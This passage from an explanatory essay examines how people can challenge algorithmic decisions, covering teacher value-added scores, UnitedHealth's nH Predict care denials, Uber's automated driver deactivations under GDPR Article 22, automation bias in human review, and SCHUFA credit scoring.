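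The best evidence for the scores comes from studies that assigned teachers to classes at random. According to the American Statistical Association, teachers who had scored higher in the past tended to have students who gained more, though the correlations were generally below 0.5. The association adds that these studies took place where little depended on the scores. *Discussion of the American Statistical Association's Statement (2014) on Using Value-Added Models*, a reply by researchers in the field, says that research has largely resolved some of the issues the association raised. The scores seem to contain real information about teachers. Averages over many teachers can help a district compare training programmes, but a correlation below 0.5 is much weaker support for dismissing an individual teacher.

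### What a checkable score requires

Houston's teachers had an explanation of the method, and Ploug and Holm's five items on performance would have added its error rates and main inputs. Ruth still could not have checked her own result unless someone could run the same version of the software on the same inputs and get −20 again.

The vendor therefore has to store each version with its settings and estimated weights, and the vendor or the district has to keep the data as they were on the day of the run, including the list of students the program left out. SAS's Texas rules exclude retests, scores of zero and results that look inconsistent with a student's other scores, and most subjects require three earlier scores. In a class of 25, a few exclusions can noticeably change the average, so Ruth should learn which students the program left out and why.

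Rerunning a program can reproduce its bugs, so an expert should also test it on invented classes for which the right answer is known, or write a separate program from the published method and compare the results. SAS has made the second option easier by publishing its equations for Texas. Districts there have been able to use the state's model in teacher evaluations since 2025–26, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas VAM Is Now Available as a Student Growth Measure Option* (2025). The model also produces a simpler figure, the share of students who reached their expected scores, which is 80% if 48 of 60 did. A teacher who receives her students' actual and expected scores can check that share herself, but checking the expected scores takes statewide data.

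The report should show the uncertainty next to the rating. Ruth's score of −20 has a 95% margin of roughly 16 points, so her result could plausibly be anywhere from −36 to −4. A principal who sees that range has more reason to look at other evidence than one who sees only "well below". The district should also check whether these margins are realistic, for example by comparing the same teachers' scores across years.

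Where the code is secret, an independent expert needs to be able to run it on the actual data, under a duty of confidentiality. Rothstein's laptop session shows that permission to read the code may not be enough. Few teachers could pay for such an expert, so the district should commission a yearly audit and let the union help choose the auditor. There should be a further check when a teacher facing dismissal identifies a possible error. EU law also has to reconcile trade secrets with a person's right to information about credit scores. Under Smith's reasoning, a public employer may buy scores from a vendor that refuses this access, but may not dismiss a teacher because of them.

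## Challenging predicted recovery times at UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, an article critical of the company, his family disagreed and paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. In November 2023 his estate and that of another patient sued, alleging in *Plaintiffs’ Class Action Complaint* (2023) that UnitedHealth had used AI "in place of real medical professionals" to refuse care. Unlike Houston's teachers, who disputed scores for a school year that was already over, patients like Lokken have to dispute a forecast while they are still recovering, and may have only a day to do it.

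Lokken had a Medicare Advantage plan, which is a private version of Medicare. Medicare is the federal health insurance mainly for people over 65. Medicare Advantage plans pay for stays in skilled nursing facilities, where patients receive daily nursing or therapy after leaving hospital. The insurer first decides whether to pay for admission (prior authorization), then reviews during the stay whether to keep paying.

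### What the tool estimates and who decides

The software in the case, nH Predict, belongs to naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that reviews this kind of care. It compares a patient with similar people in a database of about six million. According to *UnitedHealth Group's 'Flawed' AI Model Wrongfully Denies Elderly Patients Post-Acute Care Coverage*, a summary of the complaint, the comparison uses diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists the tool's estimates, which include the length of the stay, how much therapy the patient will need, how far she will improve, what help she will need afterwards and her risk of returning to hospital.

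The two sides disagree about how staff use these estimates. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth made employees follow the forecast under threat of dismissal, whatever the patient's own doctor recommended. They cite an investigation by the news site STAT which, according to Healthcare Finance News, suggests that employees had a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to an average over many patients, an employee could allow one patient more time but would have to offset it with shorter stays for others.

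UnitedHealth says the tool helps guide care and does not decide coverage. Its care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, use the forecast to plan a patient's discharge, for instance by arranging home care. They can approve payment, but only a physician can refuse it, after reviewing the case against Medicare's criteria and without relying on nH Predict. The company says naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 of these physicians.

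UnitedHealth does acknowledge that coordinators consult nH Predict when they set the date of a patient's next review. At that review, they either approve more time or refer the case to a physician. The date can affect coverage even if the physician never sees the forecast, because a patient reviewed on day 15 can lose coverage ten days earlier than one reviewed on day 25. UnitedHealth says coordinators set the dates by their own clinical judgement. If they also had to meet a 1% target, they would have had a strong reason to follow the software.

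No court has decided which account is true.

### Why only the contract claims survived

Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven state-law claims in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). Federal law regulates how Medicare Advantage plans decide coverage and displaces state law on the same subject. Tunheim therefore could not apply state rules to decide whether UnitedHealth had acted reasonably in refusing care or in using nH Predict.

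The claims for breach of contract and of the implied duty of good faith survived because they are based on UnitedHealth's documents. In them, the company told members that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care, and did not mention AI. A court can check whether the company kept that promise without deciding how much care anyone needed.

This shifted the lawsuit from whether the forecasts were wrong to who made the decisions. The plaintiffs could win by proving that software made them and lose if physicians actually did, regardless of how accurate either was. A patient who says she needed more care has to use Medicare's own appeals process.

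None of the plaintiffs had finished those appeals, which the law normally requires before a lawsuit. Tunheim excused them for two reasons. Patients who go without care can suffer injuries that later payment will not repair. The plaintiffs also alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that came near the final stage, so that hardly any claims could reach a court. At that point in the case, Tunheim had to assume that these allegations were true.

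The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March by Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins, gave the plaintiffs access to much more information. It requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' judgement. The company must also produce records of its internal AI Review Board, of the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the relevant staff. But Elkins did not require it to disclose the tool's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines, which she considered irrelevant to the contract claims. That is reasonable if the question is who made the decisions, but someone trying to show that the forecasts were inaccurate would need at least the data.

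Elkins also cited a Senate investigation's finding that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, but naviHealth brought its own reviewers and procedures as well as its software, and the timing does not show which of them caused the increase.

The court has not yet certified a class, so the case does not formally cover other members. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request certification and planned for the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026), she then extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence in September and asked both sides to propose other new dates. She also let UnitedHealth amend its answer to add the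 filed-rate defence, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has approved. The defence matters because the plaintiffs measure part of their loss as overpaid premiums in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026). They say members paid for decisions by professionals and would have paid less had they known about nH Predict. Humana, another large insurer, faces a similar suit over the same tool, which JoAnne Barrows and four others describe in *Plaintiffs’ First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023).

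### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth knew nH Predict was inaccurate, because more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. As HEALTH CARE un-covered points out, this figure covers only challenged denials, and the plaintiffs allege that only about 0.2% of patients ever appealed. Social media posts have nevertheless described the AI as having a "90% error rate".

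Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, and patients appeal 10 of them and win 9. Suppose also that every appeal reached the right answer. Then 9 denials were wrong, 1 was right, and nobody has checked the other 990. If all 990 were right, the insurer wrongly denied 9 of 1,000, or 0.9%. If all 990 were wrong, it wrongly denied 999 of 1,000, or 99.9%. More generally, if patients appeal a share *a* of denials and win a share *r* of their appeals, the share of denials that were wrong lies between

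*ar* and *ar* + (1 − *a*)

The share of denials that were wrong would probably be close to 90% if the appeals were a large random sample of denials, but patients choose whether to appeal. Suppose 50 of 1,000 denials were wrong, and 9 of those 50 patients appealed because the mistakes were obvious, along with 1 of the other 950. Patients would win 90% of appeals, although only 5% of denials were wrong. Appeals could also understate the share of wrong denials, since the sickest patients may be the most likely to need more care and the least able to ask for it.

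A reversal also doesn't always correct a mistake. A hospital may leave a therapist's notes out of its first request and include them in the appeal, in which case the insurer's refusal was reasonable given the file it had. An insurer may also give in because fighting costs more than paying. Even a reliable error rate for denials would not be the error rate of nH Predict, because UnitedHealth says a physician makes each denial independently. Appeals also can't be used to count forecasts that were too long, because nobody appeals those.

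### How many patients appeal and win

The newest yearly figures are in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, by the health research organisation KFF. Insurers denied 4.1 million requests for care of all kinds that year, and patients or their providers appealed 11.5% of those denials, up from 7.5% in 2019. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers decisions on admission to skilled nursing facilities, made by 19 insurers in June 2024. The last column of the table applies the formula above, again assuming that appeals reached the right answer.

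| Requests | Denied | Denials appealed | Appeals won | Share of denials that could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prior authorization, 2024 (KFF) | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7%, wholly or partly | 9% to 98% |
| Skilled nursing admission, June 2024 (HHS OIG) | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |

The ranges are wide, but at their lower limits, insurers denied 1,200 of every 10,000 requests for a skilled nursing admission. Patients or providers appealed 216 of those denials and won about 205 of the appeals, which left 984 denials unchallenged. The HHS OIG concluded that insurers had refused some patients care they needed, and that the unchallenged denials were also a concern.

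UnitedHealth's figures were higher still. naviHealth handled half of all the requests, for UnitedHealthcare and other insurers, and the insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal. UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of its appealed denials, according to a letter to the company from two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026). But these figures cannot settle the argument over nH Predict, because UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using the tool for prior authorization in May 2023, a year before the period reviewed. If so, the reversals point to a problem in how naviHealth reviewed admissions that did not depend on the tool.

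Appeal results for one service also do not carry over to another. In HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, insurers reversed only 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals. Figures are harder to find for stays like Lokken's, where the insurer ended coverage. The senators asked UnitedHealthcare how many notices ending coverage it had sent, how many patients had appealed successfully, and how many of those patients then received another notice.

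Connole reports that AHIP, the insurers' trade body, objects that the inspector general ignored well-documented variation in the cost and quality of care after hospital. Such variation is a good reason to review requests, since some patients may stay in a facility longer than they need to. But it does not explain why insurers reversed nearly every skilled nursing denial they were asked to reconsider.

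### An appeal that must begin within a day

Suppose Helen, who is 84 and lives alone on the third floor, is recovering from a broken hip in a nursing facility. nH Predict has forecast a stay of 17 days. After a review on day 15, a Monday, she receives a notice that her coverage will end on Wednesday.

Federal rules require at least two days' notice. Helen must request a fast appeal by noon on Tuesday, the day before coverage ends. The appeal goes to a Quality Improvement Organization, an independent body that reviews Medicare decisions. It must decide by the end of the day after it receives the information it needs, so she could have an answer on Wednesday. If she loses, she has 60 days to ask the same organisation to reconsider, and it has up to 14 days to reply. After that she can go to an administrative law judge and then to the Medicare Appeals Council.

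The first appeal is fast, but the later ones are too slow for someone who needs therapy every day. If Helen loses the first, she must leave or pay for her own care from Thursday. At $400 a day, waiting 14 days for the second decision would cost her $5,600. UnitedHealthcare would owe her that money if she won, but this only helps patients who can afford to pay first. Families in the named cases against UnitedHealth paid around $220,000 between them, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered.

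A patient who is refused admission follows a different procedure. She appeals first to the insurer, which must answer within 72 hours if the case is urgent. The inspector general's figures therefore mostly show insurers reversing their own decisions.

Few people appeal, for understandable reasons. Helen is ill, the deadline is short, and she may have no relative who can make the call. Some patients agree with the decision or are glad to go home. The first notice also does not give the detailed reasons. According to UnitedHealth Group, a patient receives a Detailed Explanation of Non-Coverage only if she appeals, so Helen must decide whether to dispute the reasons before she has read them. If the plaintiffs are right about repeated denials, winning may also only briefly delay the next notice.

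### What Helen needs to dispute the forecast

Ploug and Holm's requirements on performance include the key inputs behind a result, the alternatives, and what would lead to reconsideration. All three would help Helen, as long as they cover the decision to stop paying as well as the forecast.

If the forecast influenced the review, Helen needs to see the data behind it. Her file might wrongly record that she lives with her daughter, which could make an early return home look safe. Even a correct forecast would not justify stopping payment, because Medicare coverage depends on, among other things, whether she needs daily skilled nursing or therapy that in practice only a skilled nursing facility can provide. Federal rules also require the insurer to consider her medical history, her physician's recommendations and her clinical notes. If the insurer's reason is that she can climb a flight of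 stairs without help, she can dispute it by asking her therapist to test her, but no such test can check a claim that patients like her usually leave after 17 days.

The alternatives here differ in where Helen would receive care and how much she would get. The physician may have concluded that she could manage at home with a therapist visiting three times a week. If the notice says so, she can reply that her building has no lift and that she still needs therapy every day. She should also learn what evidence would reopen the decision, such as a failed stair test, an infected wound or a therapist's statement that she needs ten more days of daily treatment.

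Helen also needs to know how much the stays of similar patients varied. Suppose the median was 17 days, and half of those patients left between day 12 and day 25. The forecast would be accurate, but half of the patients would still have stayed longer than 17 days. An insurer that used the forecast as an end date would end coverage for many people who were recovering at an ordinary pace.

If an insurer stops paying on day 17 because its tool predicted a 17-day stay, many patients will leave that day, and its records will seem to confirm the prediction. The insurer might never notice if patients needed longer. Comparing predicted with actual stays is therefore a poor test of the tool once its predictions affect payment. The insurer should also check how patients did after they left, including how many fell, returned to hospital or could not look after themselves.

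### What the insurer owes

An insurer can estimate how often its denials are wrong by auditing a random sample of them, whether or not anyone appealed. Suppose independent clinicians re-examine 200 denials without seeing the forecast or the original reviewer's conclusion. If they find 60 wrong, the estimated error rate is 30%, with a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The inspector general has already examined individual claims in this way. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, an earlier review found that large insurers had denied post-hospital care that traditional Medicare would have covered.

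The sample should include enough people from groups with unusual results. In June 2024, insurers denied 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% of requests from everyone else. Some of that gap may reflect different medical needs. Unlike a reversal rate, an audit could check whether it does.

Appeals are still worth counting because they can reveal a problem quickly. If an insurer reverses 95% of one type of denial, it should re-examine the unchallenged denials of that type without waiting for patients to appeal. The inspector general recommended that CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, regularly collect data on individual requests, including the type of service and the reviewing contractor. Those data would also let outsiders see such patterns.

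Every patient should receive individual clinical reasons with the first notice. A physician who has properly reviewed the case already knows them, so most of the extra work is writing them down clearly. Half a page about Helen's walking, her stairs and her need for daily therapy would be more useful to her than a technical account of nH Predict.

The insurer should also keep paying until the independent organisation has decided the first appeal, and should not reclaim the money if an honest appeal fails. This would encourage some weak appeals, but at $400 a day an extra two days would cost the insurer only $800. Waiting without coverage would do more harm to a patient who went home before she could walk safely. If the patient wins, the insurer should have to identify a change in her condition before it sends another notice.

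## Who decided to deactivate Uber's drivers

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software cut drivers off from its platform without any human involvement. The AP did not have to show that these drivers were honest or good at their work. UnitedHealth's patients also complain about who made the decision, but no court has yet established the facts in their case.

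The Uber case began in 2020, when the French human rights association Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch regulator, the AP, took over because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The case covers events from 2018 to 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers if it detected signs of fraud or if customers rated them too low. If the ratings stayed low, the block became permanent. Reuters reports that the signs of fraud included taking unnecessary detours that raised the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them.

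According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the AP found a "complete absence of human intervention". It concluded that these were solely automated decisions with a significant effect, which Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits unless an exception applies. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decision-making. This made the lack of human involvement harder to challenge, because a driver who doesn't know that software blocked him has no reason to complain that nobody looked at his case.

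Uber disputes the facts. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it did not permanently remove anyone for fraud without human review, and that it had never automated permanent removals. Drivers could also dispute a suspension. Uber called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had removed only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. TechSpot reports that Uber describes the policies as historical and says its current process includes human review.

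The figure of 126 matters to the size of the fine, but it covers one year and leaves out every temporary block. PPC Land (2026) reports that the AP has not published a total, and calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%. A driver's chance to appeal doesn't answer the main finding either, because Article 22 concerns how a company reaches a decision, and a person who looks at the decision a week later took no part in reaching it. Uber has appealed against the fine, and no court had ruled on it when the European Data Protection Board published its summary in October 2026.

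### The two employees in Kraków

Four drivers whom Uber had removed for alleged fraud asked the Amsterdam District Court for information about the decisions. Uber answered that software only detected possible fraud, and that two employees of its risk team had to agree before Uber removed anyone. In March 2021 the judge ruled that this counted as human involvement, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*.

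The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed most of that ruling on 4 April 2023. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes the process Uber presented, in which software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect fraud and employees then had to analyse other facts and circumstances under internal protocols. As described, this was a real review, but Uber did not explain how the employees had influenced the decisions. The court also saw no evidence that anyone had contacted three of the four drivers or let them give their side. It held that the decisions about these three were solely automated.

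Fountain Court Chambers, one of whose barristers advised the drivers' lawyer, quotes the court as saying that the reviews by employees in Kraków were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a temporary block and based its decision on that conversation.

The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating him, which made it plausible that a person had taken part in the decision. The interview did not show that the decision was right, since an employee can hear a driver out and still accept the software's conclusion.

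Uber had the records of the work its employees did in Kraków but did not produce enough of them to convince the court. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that those employees did nothing. It is sensible to expect the proof from Uber, since no driver could have known what happened in the Kraków office.

The court also ordered Uber to explain the decisions to the three drivers. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on this and two related rulings, says that companies must disclose the factors they considered and the weight of each "at an aggregate level", fully enough for a driver to understand the reasons. Uber objected that fraudsters and competitors could exploit the information, but the court found that this could not justify withholding all of it. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers'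 union ADCU, the District Court found in October 2023 that Uber had still not complied in two drivers' cases.

### Four ways to divide the work

Suppose Karim drives full-time for a ride-hailing platform, and its software detects that three of his trips last week were much longer than the shortest route. The platform could use this result in several ways.

| The software's role | What happens to Karim | Does Article 22 apply? |
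|---|---|---|
| It screens | The software lists the trips as unusual, and an employee investigates them from scratch | Normally not |
| It recommends | The software reports "probable fraud" and proposes removal, and an employee weighs this against other evidence | Not if the employee really weighs it |
| It decides subject to approval | The software prepares the removal, which takes effect when an employee confirms it | Yes, if the confirmation is a formality |
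| It decides alone | The software blocks his account at once | Yes |

A platform can combine these roles, for example by letting software block Karim on Friday evening and having an employee investigate on Tuesday before deciding whether to remove him permanently. Even if the employee investigates well, Karim has already lost a weekend's income because of a decision nobody had reviewed.

A person examines every case that could end badly when software picks out drivers for investigation, but if software picks which job applicants a recruiter will see, nobody examines the rest, and their exclusion is fully automated. The Court of Justice went further in a case about German credit scores, holding that a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

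The middle two rows of the table can look identical from outside, because in both an employee sees the software's result and presses a button. They differ in what else she looked at, whether she had time to think, and whether she could have said no.

### Why a company might want a nominal reviewer

Suppose the platform's software proposes to remove 1,000 drivers a week. If an employee spends half an hour on each, reading the messages, checking the route and calling the driver, the reviews take 500 hours, which is full-time work for more than twelve people. At 30 seconds each, one person can finish them in little more than a working day.

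A rule limited to solely automated decisions gives the company another reason to choose the cheap version. If the 30-second review counts as human involvement, Article 22 no longer applies, and the driver loses his right under it to contest the decision. The Amsterdam court also held that the right to information about the logic involved covers only solely automated decisions. The company could therefore escape both duties by adding one employee, without making Karim any better off.

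Metikoš thinks the court read the law too narrowly, because software can have a decisive influence even when a human makes the final decision, and the person affected then has the same interest in an explanation. He points out that the Austrian data protection authority granted such a request in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated, and he hopes the Austrian reading will prevail. His argument is strong, because under the Dutch reading Karim must show that the human review was only a formality before he can get information that might help him show it.

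The requirement of meaningful involvement is supposed to prevent this evasion, and in July 2025 the AP published guidance on what it means in practice. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a Dutch government notice, mentions examples and questions about people, technology, design, process and governance. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, reviewers should consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm left out. They need enough understanding of AI to judge its output, a manageable workload, and real authority to overrule the software. The organisation should design the screen so that it does not encourage reviewers to agree with the software, train them, and monitor how often they overrule it.

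The first of these matters most for Karim. All three of his long trips may have been detours around a bridge that the city closed that week. If the employee sees only the distances and a fraud score, she has the same information as the software and will probably reach the same result. She needs to see a map of the closures or talk to Karim.

### Do reviewers catch the software's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output too readily. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category for about 80% of the scans with a correct suggestion, but for only about 20% of those with a wrong one. For the most experienced, the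 figure fell from 82% to 46%. These were trained specialists looking at the original images, and a hurried employee on a risk team may have less training and less of the original evidence.

Other experiments suggest that the computer is only part of the problem. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave people in the Netherlands a prediction and attributed it either to an algorithm or to a human expert. Neither the 605 participants in the first study nor the 904 in the second followed the algorithm more than the expert. In the second study, people followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group, whichever source it was attributed to. In a third study, of 1,345 civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc again found no greater deference to the algorithm, and they found no effect of stereotypes. They ran this study shortly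 after a national scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits, which may have made officials more careful.

If people defer to any confident advice, replacing the software with a human first reviewer would not make the second reviewer more independent. Letting the second reviewer form a view before seeing the first result would help more. Eva might ask a second radiologist to do the same.

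Some evidence also counts against human review. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release defendants before trial. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and the other 10% did better. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to do better than people alone when people were better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

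Simple arithmetic shows how a review can do harm. Let *e* be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those that reviewers correct, and *w* the share of right decisions that they wrongly reverse. Review reduces the total number of mistakes only if

*ce* > *w*(1 − *e*)

Suppose software blocks 1,000 drivers, 100 of them wrongly. If reviewers lift 40% of the wrong blocks, 60 remain. If they also lift 5% of the 900 correct blocks, they add 45 new mistakes, and the total number of mistakes rises from 100 to 105. Reviewers who lift 80% of the wrong blocks and only 2% of the correct ones would reduce the total to 38.

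The two kinds of mistake are not equally serious. A wrong block can leave a driver unable to pay his rent, while a wrongly reinstated driver may overcharge a few passengers before the software flags him again. If the platform suspects an assault instead of a detour, wrongly reinstating the driver is the more serious mistake. A company that wants to defend its review process should therefore measure both kinds of mistake and say how it weighs them.

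### The case for waiting until a driver objects

These numbers also support reviewing only the decisions that people challenge. Suppose 60 of the 100 wrongly blocked drivers appeal, along with 40 of the other 900. The weaker reviewers would then restore 24 drivers correctly and 2 wrongly, reducing the total number of mistakes to 78, whereas reviewing every case increased the total. Drivers who appeal are more likely to have a good case, and they bring facts that the software did not have, such as the closed bridge. Reviewers also have 100 cases instead of 1,000, so they can spend ten times as long on each.

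The better reviewers, by contrast, would leave about 53 mistakes if they saw only the appeals and 38 if they saw every case. Review on appeal is therefore most attractive where human judgement adds little to an ordinary case. It also suits urgent decisions. A platform that receives a credible report of an assault at two in the morning has good reason to block the driver first and investigate in the next few hours.

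British law now leans towards allowing automated decisions with human review afterwards. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains that companies in the UK can make solely automated decisions based on their legitimate interests if they inform people and let them obtain human review. The law firm adds that this does not mean Uber's process would have been legal there. The GDPR also accepts review after the decision where one of its exceptions applies, because Article 22(3) then entitles the person to human intervention.

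The foundation WIE International has brought a collective claim in the Netherlands, published by Rechtspraak as *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*. It alleges that Uber also violates Article 22 when software sets a driver's pay for each trip and chooses who is offered it. No employee could sensibly approve every fare within seconds, so if the claim succeeds, the useful remedy will probably be for people to examine the rules and their results over many trips, and to review individual fares when a driver complains.

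Review on appeal is weak because many people never ask for it. In a survey of 1,480 Dutch adults that the research firm Invior carried out for the AP, 37% did not know they had a right to human intervention, while 81% knew they could have their data corrected or deleted (PPC Land, 2026). The same share, 37%, though not necessarily the same people, believed in a right "not to be treated by a computer", which the researchers had invented.

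Of all the survey's respondents, 19% said that an organisation had made an adverse decision about them that it could not explain. Among these people, 44% had complained to the organisation and 39% had not complained to anyone. Almost a third of those who had not complained did not know that they could, and about a quarter did not know where or how. These last two figures describe only about 110 people. The question also did not establish whether software had made the decisions. Only 15% of those invited answered the online questionnaire, so people who rarely use computers may be missing. If so, awareness in the whole population is probably even lower.

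People also have trouble recognising automated decisions. The researchers described someone who had waited years for social housing without being invited to a viewing, while others in the same position were invited. Only 36% of respondents thought an algorithm was probably involved. The description was based on a real case in which a man used his right of access and discovered that software had miscalculated his income and excluded him. He might never have used even an excellent right of appeal, because nobody had told him there was a decision to appeal against.

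A fair system of review on appeal would therefore need a clear notice with every decision, an easy way to reply and a quick answer. If Karim normally earns €150 a day and works five days a week, waiting two weeks for a reviewer costs him €1,500, which the company should pay back if he wins. An employee should look at the case before a permanent block takes effect, since there is no emergency to justify blocking him first.

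### New duties for platforms, and a possible retreat

Article 10 of the EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, so review on appeal alone is not enough for these most serious decisions. The requirement seems to rule out even a brief automatic suspension, and that may prove awkward in emergencies. The people who oversee the software must have the competence, training and authority to overrule it, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so.

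Article 11 adds a right to an explanation of decisions that an automated system has taken or supported. Because this includes supported decisions, Karim no longer has to prove that an employee's approval was a formality. The platform must give him a contact person with whom he can discuss the decision, and written reasons no later than the day a suspension takes effect. If he asks for a review, the platform must give him a precise, reasoned reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed his rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, compensate him.

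The directive protects self-employed drivers as well as employees, but it covers only platform work, so it would not help a job applicant or a borrower. It also depends on national legislation, and a driver in a country that has missed the deadline for passing it generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company.

Outside platform work, the law may become more permissive. The Digital Omnibus proposal would turn Article 22 from a right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. PPC Land comments that Uber's conduct would have been analysed differently under this rule. Uber might have had a better defence, but it would still have had to show that blocking drivers was necessary for its contracts with them. The proposal would also keep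 the safeguards in Article 22(3) and the duty to inform, and the AP found that Uber had also breached that duty.

The member states' governments accept the change to the contract exception. If the European Parliament also agrees, the quality of review on appeal will matter more, because the appeal will be the only contact with a human for more people.

### What Karim should be able to find out

Ploug and Holm ask what the software did, what people did and who is responsible. In their scheme, a hospital has to answer these questions only when a patient challenges the diagnosis. A platform should answer them in its first message to a driver, because he has no doctor to tell him that software was involved. The message could say that software blocked his account at 18:05 on Friday because of three long trips, and that nobody has yet examined them. If an employee has confirmed the block, the message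 should say what she looked at besides the software's result.

The message should also name a person who is responsible for the review and can reply. This need not be the employee who made the first decision, since she may reasonably fear threats from angry drivers, but the company must know who she was. The company remains answerable for the decision, because otherwise it could blame a badly paid reviewer for a system that gave her 30 seconds to decide.

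The responsible person needs the authority to restore the account and pay for lost earnings without asking the team that built the software. Formal authority is not enough if the person risks being penalized for using it. If UnitedHealth's coordinators had to keep stays within 1% of a forecast, as the plaintiffs allege, they could not freely depart from it, whatever their job description said. A platform should not set targets for how often reviewers agree with the software, and it should have someone other than the first reviewer hear appeals.

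Finally, the company has to keep records of each review, including what the employee saw, how long she spent, what she decided and why. An explanation of ERAF's dozens of rules could have shown the Amsterdam drivers why the software flagged them, but not whether anyone in Kraków had questioned the result. Review records could have settled that question, either in Uber's favour or in the drivers'.

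The records should show how often reviewers overrule the software, but what this rate means depends on how many blocks were wrong. Reviewers who reverse 10 of 1,000 blocks may have caught every error if only 10 were wrong, but if 200 were wrong, they missed at least 190. The company can check how well reviewers catch errors by occasionally adding test cases that it knows the software got wrong. If reviewers approve 45 of 50 such cases, their approval of Karim's removal is very weak evidence that it was right, and the company should change the process before it removes anyone else.

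## What credit scorers in Austria and Germany must explain

Unlike a driver removed by Uber, a borrower refused a loan because of a credit score has to ask two companies for reasons, the bank and the credit bureau that calculated the score, and each can send her to the other. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) addressed this problem in 2023 and ruled in 2025 on what a scorer must explain. In March 2026 SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau, went further than either ruling required by introducing a score that people can add up themselves.

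### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA predicts whether someone will pay from how people with similar characteristics have paid in the past. In 2018 a lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held about her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It would not say which facts it had used or how much each one counted, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

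The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse accepted this answer. OQ challenged the commissioner in the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. If it could not, no one might have to explain the logic involved to OQ. The lender had made the decision but could hardly explain a calculation it had never seen, while SCHUFA, which knew how it had calculated the score, took the view that it had made no decision.

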